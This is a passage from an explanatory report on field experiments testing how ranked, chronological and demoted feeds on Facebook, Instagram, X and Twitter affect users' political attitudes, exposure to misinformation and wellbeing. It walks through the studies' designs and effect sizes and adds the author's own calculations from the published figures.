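The like-minded share of the feed fell from 53.7 percent in the control group to 36.2 percent in the treatment group. On a typical day, a person in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, and a person in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from such sources. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent of the feed. Posts from sources on neither side rose more, from 25.6 to 35.9 percent, because most people follow few accounts they disagree with.

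As a side effect of the demotion, uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of the feed, and posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent. The misinformation count was narrower than the one in the chronological experiment. Time on Facebook did not detectably change. A rule inside the ranked feed therefore reduced both incivility and misinformation, while chronological order on Facebook had reduced incivility but increased misinformation.

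Participants' behavior partly counteracted the change. They were more likely than the control group to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to engage with posts from the other side.

Seven of the eight main attitude measures, including affective polarization, changed by 0.03 standard deviations or less. The eighth, how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056. Critics of echo chambers would expect the opposite, but the estimate was imprecise and Nyhan and colleagues treat it as a null result. None of the 272 estimates for particular groups, such as the most partisan or the least digitally literate, was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

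Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut posts from untrustworthy sources in volunteers' feeds by about 70 percent on both platforms over the same three months. Nearly 16,000 people took part, half of them in the treatment group. The researchers measured ten outcomes and detected no change in any of them on either platform. The outcomes included polarization, trust in the media, how far people believed false claims and how well they could distinguish such claims from true ones.

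According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), Facebook users saw an average of 5.6 posts a day from untrustworthy sources without the treatment and 2.6 with it. For Instagram users, the averages were 22.9 and 10.6. Both are falls of 54 percent. The 70 percent figure covers only the feed, so the difference presumably reflects views elsewhere, for example when people went directly to a page.

Such content was rare for most people, making up 1.1 percent of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1 percent on Instagram. But 23 percent of Facebook users received about 80 percent of it. Most of it came from sources users followed, not from recommendations or reshares. This helps explain why the chronological feed, which keeps posts from followed accounts and removes demotions, contained more of it.

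### Leaving the platform

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) tested the largest possible change to a feed, which is to stop looking at it. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27 percent of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. The comparison therefore covers the remaining five weeks.

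Some people logged in anyway, but the offer cut the share of days on which people used the platform by about 83 percent relative to the control group. Allcott and colleagues scaled up their estimates to show the effect of staying away completely for those whom the payment persuaded to leave, so their figures are slightly larger than the intention-to-treat effects. For example, a difference of 0.05 between the groups would become 0.05 / 0.83 ≈ 0.06.

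Among participants who let the researchers track their apps, the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook. People who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes on Instagram, other social apps and news apps combined. Those who left Instagram moved more than half of their 16 minutes to other social apps. After the payments stopped, the group that had left Facebook still spent 23 percent less time on it than the control group through the end of December.

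Leaving Facebook reduced news knowledge, the ability to tell recent events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. It may also have made people better at telling true claims from misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations, though this result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants who left were less likely to believe, for instance, that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. The two effects partly cancelled out, and the overall knowledge index barely changed.

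Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.090 on Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not detectably change, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

Affective polarization fell by 0.031 standard deviations among people who left Facebook (95 percent interval −0.062 to 0.000) and by 0.030 among those who left Instagram (−0.064 to 0.003). Neither result met the researchers' preset significance threshold. But if the samples are independent and the true effects are the same, averaging the two estimates gives a fall of 0.03, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.05. A small reduction therefore seems more likely than none. This calculation is only suggestive, because the outcome was picked from eight main outcomes after the results were known.

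Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, which is somewhat lower than Cunningham's figure. A fall of 0.03 standard deviations would undo about a year and a half of that growth. The intervals for issue polarization exclude effects larger than 0.04 in either direction.

A 2025 paper from the same experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, measured happiness, anxiety and depression among 17,802 people in the Facebook experiment and 13,480 in the Instagram one. According to Iyer's summary, leaving Facebook improved an index of the three by 0.060 standard deviations, while the gain from leaving Instagram was not significant after correction. The largest Instagram estimate, 0.111, was for women aged 18 to 24. *Facebook increases political knowledge,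 reduces well-being*, a study of deactivation during the 2022 French presidential election, pooled its results with earlier experiments and found a similar average gain of 0.05 from leaving Facebook.

These gains are small, and smaller than those from psychological interventions. They are also self-reported by people who knew they had left Facebook and might have expected to feel better. Still, the evidence that leaving Facebook improves mood is stronger than the evidence that it reduces polarization. Neither ranking nor any other single feature can be identified as the cause, because people who deactivate lose the ranked feed together with counts of likes, notifications, arguments in the comments and news about their friends.

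### How large each change was

The experiments differed widely in the share of the feed that must have disappeared or changed, which allows a rough comparison. The untrustworthy-source experiment removed 3 of about 250 daily posts on Facebook and 12 of about 1,050 on Instagram, or 1.2 percent in both cases. Removing reshares moved at least 10 percent of the feed from friends to groups and pages. Demoting like-minded sources moved 17.5 percent of the feed to other sources. For deactivation, the nearest equivalent is the 83 percent fall in days of use.

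| What the researchers removed | Participants | Length | Share of feed affected | Effect on attitudes and wellbeing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook and Instagram | Nearly 16,000 | 3 months | About 1% | No measurable effect on ten outcomes per platform |
| Reshared posts, Facebook | Drawn from 193,880 who consented | 3 months | At least 10% | No detectable effect on polarization |
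| Like-minded sources, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | About 18% | Seven of eight attitude measures within 0.03 |
| Instagram account | 15,585 | 6 weeks (control group 1 week) | About 83% of days | Affective polarization −0.030; gain in mood not significant |
| Facebook account | 19,857 | 6 weeks (control group 1 week) | About 83% of days | Affective polarization −0.031; mood +0.060 |

The result in the top row of the table was almost inevitable, because the experiment removed so few posts. Suppose that removing the whole of Facebook reduces affective polarization by 0.031 and that every post contributes equally. Removing 1.2 percent of posts would then reduce it by about 0.0004, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. Even if a post from an untrustworthy source contributed 20 times as much as an average post, the effect would be under 0.01.

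### Whether feeds matter for political attitudes

Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on several of these studies, says in the University of Warsaw's *content exposure on social media* that changes to the algorithms have a huge impact on what people see and do in their feeds but do not influence their political views. She says that most people have little interest in politics, and that those who come across misinformation already hold strong views and may have gone looking for it. A review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues similarly finds that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it out.

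*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) had similar results with a different design. It followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and combined surveys with records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study did not assign anyone to use social media more or less, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect, but it did not depend on Meta's cooperation as the feed experiments did.

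Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, argues in the UTS article that the 2026 study supports much less than this. For three months, the treatment removed about three posts a day from the feeds of volunteers who had agreed to be observed. Meta's emergency measures were already reducing misinformation for everyone, including the control group. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice, so anything they missed stayed in the feed. That gap could be large. Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers hadn't flagged had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones.

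The people most likely to be affected are also the hardest to study. Among the most exposed 2.5 percent of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources supplied at least 14 percent of what they saw. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect among heavily exposed participants either, but with less precision. In a sample of 16,000, 2.5 percent would be 400 people, or 200 in each condition. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow the margin, but the study could still miss a moderate effect.

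Rizoiu's objection about the size of the change applies less to the other experiments. Nyhan and colleagues changed nearly a fifth of the feed, although most of the posts affected were not about politics. If about 13.5 percent of like-minded posts were political, as in the rest of the participants' feeds, then seeing 51 fewer of them a day meant losing only about seven political posts. Deactivation removed nearly everything, and polarization still changed by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

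The researchers are therefore right that their estimates exclude large effects over a few months, but whether they exclude every worrying effect depends on the measure. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight attitude measures. At a growth rate of 0.021 standard deviations a year, affective polarization would take nearly six years to rise by 0.12, so this limit alone would not be very reassuring. Their estimate for affective polarization was much closer to zero, and the intervals from the deactivation experiment are also narrower.

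The timing may also have hidden an effect. An experiment before the 2018 midterm elections found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations, which is well outside the 2020 intervals. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people get so much politics from other sources during a presidential campaign that leaving one platform makes less difference. The two studies also used questions about different issues, and the earlier one was much smaller.

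None of the four experiments measured what happens when harmful content increases. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content for ethical reasons, and warn that adding more might increase polarization by more than removing it reduces polarization. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say their findings offer limited guidance on the effects of ending fact-checking. Individual-level experiments also leave out any effect of ranking on what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) regards this effect as the neglected half of the problem.

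If leaving Facebook altogether reduces affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, a chronological feed, which changes only what people see on Facebook, would probably reduce it by less. The interval in the chronological experiment ran from −0.03 to 0.03, too wide to detect an effect that small reliably. A null result would therefore be expected whether ranking causes a good part of Facebook's effect on polarization or none of it.

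## The 2023 experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments could only show what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X, and also gave a ranked feed to people who had been using a chronological one. Seven weeks of the ranked feed made these people's views on policy and current events more conservative. Taking the ranked feed away from people who already used it did not make their views less conservative.

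This casts doubt on the claim that switching off ranking removes the harm it caused. A ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, and a chronological feed keeps showing posts from those accounts after the ranking stops. The experiment offers some evidence that this happened on X, but participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, so there may be another explanation.

### Two experiments in one

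In 2023, X gave every user two feeds. The "For you" tab ranked posts and included some from accounts the user did not follow. The "Following" tab showed only posts from followed accounts, in chronological order. The researchers could therefore run the experiment by paying people to stay on one tab, without permission or internal data from X. They avoided the disputes over company influence that followed the Meta studies, but their sample was much smaller and they were less certain which feed people used.

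The polling company YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys both before and after the experiment. Their average age was about 50, two thirds used X daily, and 46 percent were Democrats and 21 percent Republicans. Each person earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and answering the final survey, in which 85 percent said they had kept to it always or most of the time. Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded their actual setting, and 89 percent of them were on their assigned feed. The main results are intention-to-treat effects, which compare participants by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it.

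Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers gave everyone an equal chance of getting either feed, whichever they had used before. This produced four groups, whose answers in the final survey appear below.

| Feed before | Feed during | People | Prioritized Republican issues | Called Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
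|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The top two rows show the results of the experiment in switching ranking on, and the bottom two show the results of switching it off. Within each pair, participants were randomly assigned to change feeds or keep the one they had, so a difference between the two rows is good evidence that the feed had an effect. Participants were not randomly assigned to the top or bottom pair.

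The group that used the chronological feed throughout was less conservative on all three measures than the other three groups, which gave similar answers. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, people who had switched from the chronological feed resembled those who had used the ranked feed all along. These results would fit a ranked feed changing people's views fairly quickly, with the change then lasting. They could also be partly a coincidence of who had originally chosen which feed. The first survey did not ask about these topics, so the researchers could not track how any individual's views changed.

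### What each switch changed

Gauthier and colleagues combined related survey questions into indexes and adjusted for participants' pre-experiment characteristics. The next table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means more engagement, more conservative views or lower wellbeing.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.140 | −0.055 |
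| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.033 | +0.010 |

When the researchers switched ranking on, engagement and every measure of policy and news attitudes rose by a statistically significant amount. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects.

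An effect of 0.124 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile of conservatism. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions but emerged after only seven weeks. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

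People whose ranking the researchers switched on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If it is real, the ranked feed mainly moved people further in a direction they were already open to.

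Party loyalties and affective polarization did not change in either experiment. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that these deeper identities may need much longer than a few weeks to change. An experiment that measured only polarization would not have detected the effect on X.

People who lost the ranked feed did not report measurably higher life satisfaction either. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a chronological feed will improve wellbeing, although the survey did not ask about specific problems such as compulsive use.

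### How an effect could outlast the ranking

To find out what each feed contained, the researchers used the browser extension to save the first 100 posts a participant would see on each tab. They had data from 784 people at the start and 599 at the end. They used a language model, Llama 3, to label the posts by political leaning and type of account, and checked a sample of its labels against human judgments.

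The two feeds differed most in how much news they showed. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7 percent of the chronological feed but only 11.3 percent of the ranked one, a gap of 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between users. The share of posts from political activists was 5.9 points higher in the ranked feed, and the share of entertainment posts was 9.1 points higher. Conservative posts were up 2.9 points and liberal posts 1.0, so the ranked feed leaned slightly to the right of the chronological one.

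The ranked feed also favored posts that were already popular. Its median post had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed.

These figures don't show which change in content moved people's opinions. It may have been the extra conservative posts or the drop in reporting from the left, since liberal news outlets lost 4.8 points of the feed and conservative outlets only 1.8. The ranked feed boosted activists on both sides by similar amounts, 3.1 points for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives, though conservatives gained more in relative terms because they started from a lower base.

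Changes in whom people followed were much more one-sided. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, those switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological one, by about 0.18 standard deviations. The number of liberal accounts or news outlets they followed was not significantly higher. In the other experiment, people who lost the ranked feed followed much the same mix of accounts as people who kept it.

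A chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a user follows. The browser extension saved both tabs whichever one a person was using, so the researchers could examine the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological one, a relative increase of 60 percent. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. People who switched back to the chronological tab would therefore have found it more conservative than when they left.

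The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. It is based on only about 145 people if the usual 24 percent of the 599 people who ran the extension at the end had started on the chronological feed. The researchers did check that the two groups' chronological feeds had not differed before the experiment.

A more important gap in the evidence is that nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again. Timothy Graham, who studies social media at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the new following patterns "endured even after switching back", but the experiment did not show this directly. One group followed more conservative accounts after gaining the ranked feed, and a different group did not follow fewer after losing it. It is reasonable to infer from these two results that the same person would do both.

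Other research makes the inference more plausible. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak, 2024) tracked about a million followers of some 5,000 Twitter users who had shared false health claims, from March to October 2023, which includes the whole experiment. Followers dropped only 0.52 percent of these accounts a month. At that rate, a person would unfollow less than 1 percent of them in seven weeks and about 6 percent in a year. Most of the accounts belonged to ordinary people, many of whom followed their followers back, so people may be quicker to drop a prominent activist. But followers in the study unfollowed other accounts only 31 percent more often, still a very low rate.

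The accounts people follow also seem to affect how they feel. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which researchers paid Twitter users to unfollow strongly partisan influencers. These users' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5 percent compared with the control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. They used the platform no less and were more satisfied with their feeds.

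Changing which accounts people followed therefore affected their feelings, while switching from a ranked to a chronological feed in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment did not. The two studies are not fully consistent, since following more conservative activists on X did not increase affective polarization. The accounts people dropped in the unfollowing experiments may have been more extreme than those newly followed on X, or seven weeks may have been too short for the new accounts to increase polarization.

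### Whether the asymmetry is real

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not establish that the effects differ, because the insignificant result may come from noisier data. In this experiment, however, the group with the insignificant result had less noisy data. These were the people who had started on the ranked feed, and there were three times as many of them as in the other group.

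A direct test is possible with the published figures. If switching ranking off exactly reversed the effect of switching it on, the two estimates would have opposite signs and add up to zero, apart from chance. For the index of all policy and news attitudes, they are +0.124 and +0.017. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023, so the sum, measured in standard errors, is

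$$\frac{0.124 + 0.017}{\sqrt{0.043^2 + 0.023^2}} \approx 2.9$$

If the effects were symmetric, a sum that far from zero would arise by chance less than once in 200 experiments. This figure is calculated from the published estimates and is not a result from the paper. The same method gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the effect of switching off. Within that interval, switching off reverses at most a quarter of the effect of switching on.

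For engagement, the sum is 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the data are compatible with a symmetric effect. Symmetry would make sense if people use X more when the feed is more entertaining and less when it isn't, regardless of any change in their opinions.

The result depends on dividing participants by their original feed. Before the experiment, Hodler (2023) registered a plan, *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, to assign about 6,000 US users to one feed or the other for six weeks and compare the two groups. The public part of the registration does not mention dividing participants by original feed or the possibility of lasting effects, though some of the entry is not public. Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected such a one-sided result.

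Suppose the researchers had instead made a single comparison of everyone on the ranked feed with everyone on the chronological one. The effect of having ranking would be +0.124 for the 24 percent who had started without it and −0.017 for the 76 percent who had started with it. The weighted average is

$$0.24 \times 0.124 - 0.76 \times 0.017 \approx 0.017$$

with a standard error of about 0.02, which is no detectable effect at all. (This too is a calculation from the published figures.) An experiment of the kind that Meta's partners ran would thus have reported another null result on X, and readers would have had no way to know that it concealed a shift in a quarter of the sample. The same arithmetic is a reason for some caution, because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find an effect somewhere. Dividing it by the feed people were already using is an obvious choice,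 however, and a p-value of 0.004 would survive a correction for having looked at two groups.

The two groups probably responded differently, but it is harder to tell whether this was because of their history with the ranked feed or because they were different kinds of people. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and those who had done so were slightly older, more often had a college degree (63 versus 56 percent) and more often used X for hard news (73 versus 68 percent).

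As a first check, Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's background characteristics, and the results hardly changed. As a second, they used those characteristics to predict how likely each person was to have started on the chronological feed. People responded differently if they had actually been using that feed, but not if they merely resembled those who had.

These checks make it unlikely that age, education or frequency of use explains the asymmetry, but they do less to rule out personality. The measured differences between the groups were small, which suggests that the measured traits poorly predicted which feed people had chosen, and that most of the reasons for the choice went unmeasured. The researchers mention a desire for control as a trait that could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to new content.

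People who accept the default might, for example, pay little attention to politics on X, while those who pick the chronological tab read it closely. Switching ranking off would then do nothing for the first group, because it had never influenced them, but switching it on would affect the second. In that case, ranking would have had no lasting effect. The distinction matters for policy because an opt-out comes too late for most existing users if effects persist, but if the groups simply differ, most of those users had little to recover from.

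The persistence explanation also has a problem. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016 and made it the default, so many people using the chronological feed in 2023 had presumably used the ranked one at some point. If exposure had permanent effects, these users should already have shown them, and seven more weeks should have added little. Perhaps they had left the ranked feed early, or had used it when it promoted different accounts, or perhaps the effects fade over a few years. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

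On balance, the evidence favors persistence, because the researchers observed a change in followed accounts that would produce it. An experiment that switched ranking on for some chronological users and then off again for half of them would come much closer to settling the question, because both changes would be randomly assigned.

### How far this explains the result at Meta

Almost everyone in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram had been using a ranked feed, possibly for years, so that experiment corresponds to the bottom half of the X table. Both comparisons found no change in political attitudes when ranking stopped. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that, in both cases, this may be because people kept seeing the persuasive accounts they had followed while ranking was active.

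The paper also cites the deactivation experiments as support, because people who leave a platform also stop seeing the accounts they followed. In the 2020 study, people who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, although the result did not meet the preset threshold for significance. The effect is in the same direction as the one on X, but it is weak evidence for this mechanism because leaving a platform removes so much besides the followed accounts.

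Persistence can explain only part of the Meta result. Affective polarization, one of the main outcomes in 2020, did not change on X even when the researchers switched ranking on. If seven weeks of exposure to the ranked feed did not raise it, we don't need a lasting effect to explain why it did not fall when they switched ranking off.

The other main outcome in 2020, issue polarization, would not change if a feed shifted Democrats and Republicans to the right by the same amount. The shift on X appears to have been greater among Republicans and independents, which should widen the gap between the parties somewhat, but measuring polarization would still be an indirect way to detect the shift.

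Two of the other Meta experiments are evidence against the persistence explanation. One demoted posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups. Another, by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, cut posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent, and most of those posts came from sources that users followed. If followed accounts kept people's attitudes in place, reducing their presence should have had some effect, but neither experiment detected one. Both removed only a handful of political posts a day, so they could have missed a small effect.

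The X experiment therefore weakens a conclusion that people drew from the Meta result, though it does less to explain the result itself. Finding no effect from switching ranking off is no longer good evidence that ranking had no effect when people first encountered it. We don't know whether Facebook's ranking had such an effect, because nobody has tested switching it on for Facebook users with unranked feeds.

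Neither experiment could measure spillovers. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated a chronological feed with data on Italian Twitter and found that this feed made audiences less segregated. Comparing individual users would not reveal this effect.

### How much depends on X in 2023

Many readers will suspect that the results are explained by the politics of Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter more than six months before the experiment, and some evidence supports this. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that in February 2023 the ranked feed boosted the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of other political accounts, and boosted Musk's own account disproportionately.

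But the tilt began before Musk owned the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found that Twitter's ranking favored the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. At least part of the tilt could therefore come from ranking posts for engagement, without any political aim. Walter Quattrociocchi, who heads a data science laboratory at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative. In another country or year, the same kind of ranking might push people to the left.

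The topics were also unusual. The criminal investigations into Trump dominated the news that summer, and opinions about a developing story are probably easier to change than opinions about abortion, for example. People also go to X for politics more than to most other platforms. About half of the posts in X's ranked feed were political, compared with 13.5 percent in Facebook's in 2020, so Facebook users would see less material that could persuade them.

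Engagement ranking has had effects outside X, though not necessarily the same ones. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 election. People with an engagement-ranked feed came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party than people with a chronological feed did. Neither Musk nor a conservative audience can explain that result, because the researchers built the ranking algorithm themselves and Bluesky's users lean left.

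X has changed a lot since 2023. Graham and a colleague found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent after he endorsed Trump in July 2024, and that right-leaning accounts then gained more visibility than progressive ones. Switching ranking on today could well have a larger effect than it did in 2023, but no one has repeated the experiment.

The Following tab, which served as the "off" setting, has also changed. According to NDTV, X now uses its AI system, Grok, to rank the tab by default, and users must select chronological order from a menu. Social Media Today reports that the ranking relies on predicted engagement and relevance to the user. A person who switches to the Following tab today still avoids most posts from strangers, but they continue to see accounts that the ranked feed led them to follow, and by default a model ranks those accounts' posts.

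## What ranked and chronological feeds show the same users

In the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, researchers changed people's feeds and surveyed the users weeks later. Researchers can also collect one person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment and compare the posts. Most of this work looked at Twitter, which became X in July 2023. In the most detailed study, the ranked feed contained more anger and hostility than the same users' chronological feed, and users were less likely to want its political posts. The ranked feed also showed them more posts from the other political side.

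This method can detect effects that later surveys may miss. Over several weeks, family, television and other news also shape someone's overall attitudes, so the feed's influence on them may be tiny by the time of a survey. Asking for a reaction immediately after a post removes most of these other influences. Comparing two feeds for the same person also controls for differences between people. Someone who finds all politics infuriating will report anger at both feeds, so that general anger has little effect on the difference between them.

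### Angry and hostile posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also downloaded the ten newest posts from the person's chronological feed. Participants then rated all 20 or so posts in random order. Some took part more than once, so the study covers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

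For each post, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If the post was political, they also said whether the author was hostile to the opposing side and whether the post had changed how they felt about people on the left and right. The percentages below come from the supplement to the preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

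| Posts | Participants' judgment | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Author is angry | 18% | 26% |
| All | Wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All | Unwanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political | Author is angry | 52% | 62% |
| Political | Hostile to the side the author opposes | 37% | 44% |
| Political | Reader feels worse about the other side | 34% | 38% |
| Political | Reader feels better about their own side | 21% | 24% |
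| Political | Wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political | Unwanted | 16% | 22% |

The ranked feed was worse on every political measure, if warmer feelings towards one's own side count as a step towards polarization. But more than half of the political posts in the chronological feed were also angry, and over a third were hostile. In both feeds, most political posts did not change how people felt about either side.

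The ranked and chronological feeds contained similar numbers of political posts. Users wanted the ranked feed's political posts less than the chronological feed's, but they wanted its posts overall slightly more, so they must have preferred its nonpolitical posts. Twitter's ranking seems to have selected entertainment and hobby posts, for example, reasonably well, but political posts poorly.

Across all posts, the ranked feed worsened feelings towards the other side by 0.17 standard deviations and improved feelings towards the reader's own side by 0.08. These numbers are not comparable with the limit of about 0.03 from the Facebook experiment, because a standard deviation there described how much people's overall attitudes vary, while here it describes how much people vary in their average reaction to the posts in their chronological feed. On the original scale, which ran from −2 (much worse)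 to 2 (much better), the ranked feed lowered the average reaction towards the other side only from −0.11 to −0.15.

The paired design does make the study precise for its size. The effect on whether users wanted the posts was 0.065 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.023, which implies a standard error of about 0.0285. If the researchers had instead put different people in each group, with *N* people in total, the standard error would have been about 2/√*N*. They would have needed

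$$N = \left(\frac{2}{0.0285}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}900$$

people, or six times as many. Still, the Facebook experiment had about 23,000 participants, so precision cannot be the main reason why it found no change in attitudes. The more important difference is that it asked about lasting attitudes and Milli and colleagues asked about reactions to particular posts.

Some of these results may be specific to Twitter in early 2023. Elon Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds (roughly 8 percent of posts) and 151 times in the chronological ones (1 percent). The news outlet Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had altered its code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. News organizations lost the most from ranking. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds but only 14 times in the ranked ones. Gauthier and colleagues later also measured a drop in news on X. The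 participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But the main differences remained when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the posts instead of the participants.

Ranking increased users' exposure to opposing views. Posts from the other side made up 16 percent of political posts in the ranked feed and 11 percent in the chronological one, according to an earlier version of the paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The increase came from left-leaning users' feeds, where the share doubled from 8 to 16 percent, while it stayed at 21 percent for right-leaning users. This added contact may not improve relations between the two sides, because posts that left-leaning users rated as far right also nearly tripled, from 2.3 to 6.2 percent of the political posts they saw.

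### Ordering the same posts by what users want

Milli and colleagues also tested a third ordering, a "stated preference" feed. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want to see them. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random. Nobody used this feed, but the researchers already had ratings for every post in it. They also built a variant that subtracted half a point from any hostile post. The table compares all three with the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

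| Outcome | Engagement ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in posts | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility in posts | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Feelings towards the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Feelings towards own side | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Ordering posts by users' stated preferences removed most of the anger and hostility that engagement ranking had added. The resulting feed was still slightly angrier than the chronological one, but about half the posts in the pool it drew from came from the engagement ranking. On a scale from 0 to 4, posts averaged 0.35 for anger in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the ranked one, so ten posts drawn at random from the pool would have averaged about 0.45. The stated preference feed averaged 0.40, so users' choices did lean away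 from anger.

As a side effect, the stated preference feed showed readers a larger share of political posts from their own side, and a smaller share from the other, than either the engagement-ranked or the chronological feed. It reduced hostility mostly by dropping posts that attacked the reader's side, apparently because people objected to hostility when their side was the target. Attacks on the other side made up 33 percent of its political posts, compared with 34 percent in the engagement-ranked feed.

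The penalty for hostility halved that figure to 17 percent. The half-point penalty was too small to push a post the user wanted below one they were indifferent to, so in effect it only broke ties, and users got just as many posts they wanted. This version contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the chronological feed, without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. In this simulation, ranking towards a better target reduced hostility more than removing ranking did.

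This analysis was exploratory and used only about 20 posts per person. Large gains in satisfaction were also guaranteed, because the simulation picked posts using the same answers it then used to measure satisfaction. A working platform would face a harder problem. It would have to predict whether a user wants a post, since users rarely say so, and identify hostility reliably.

### Whose posts Twitter's ranking promoted

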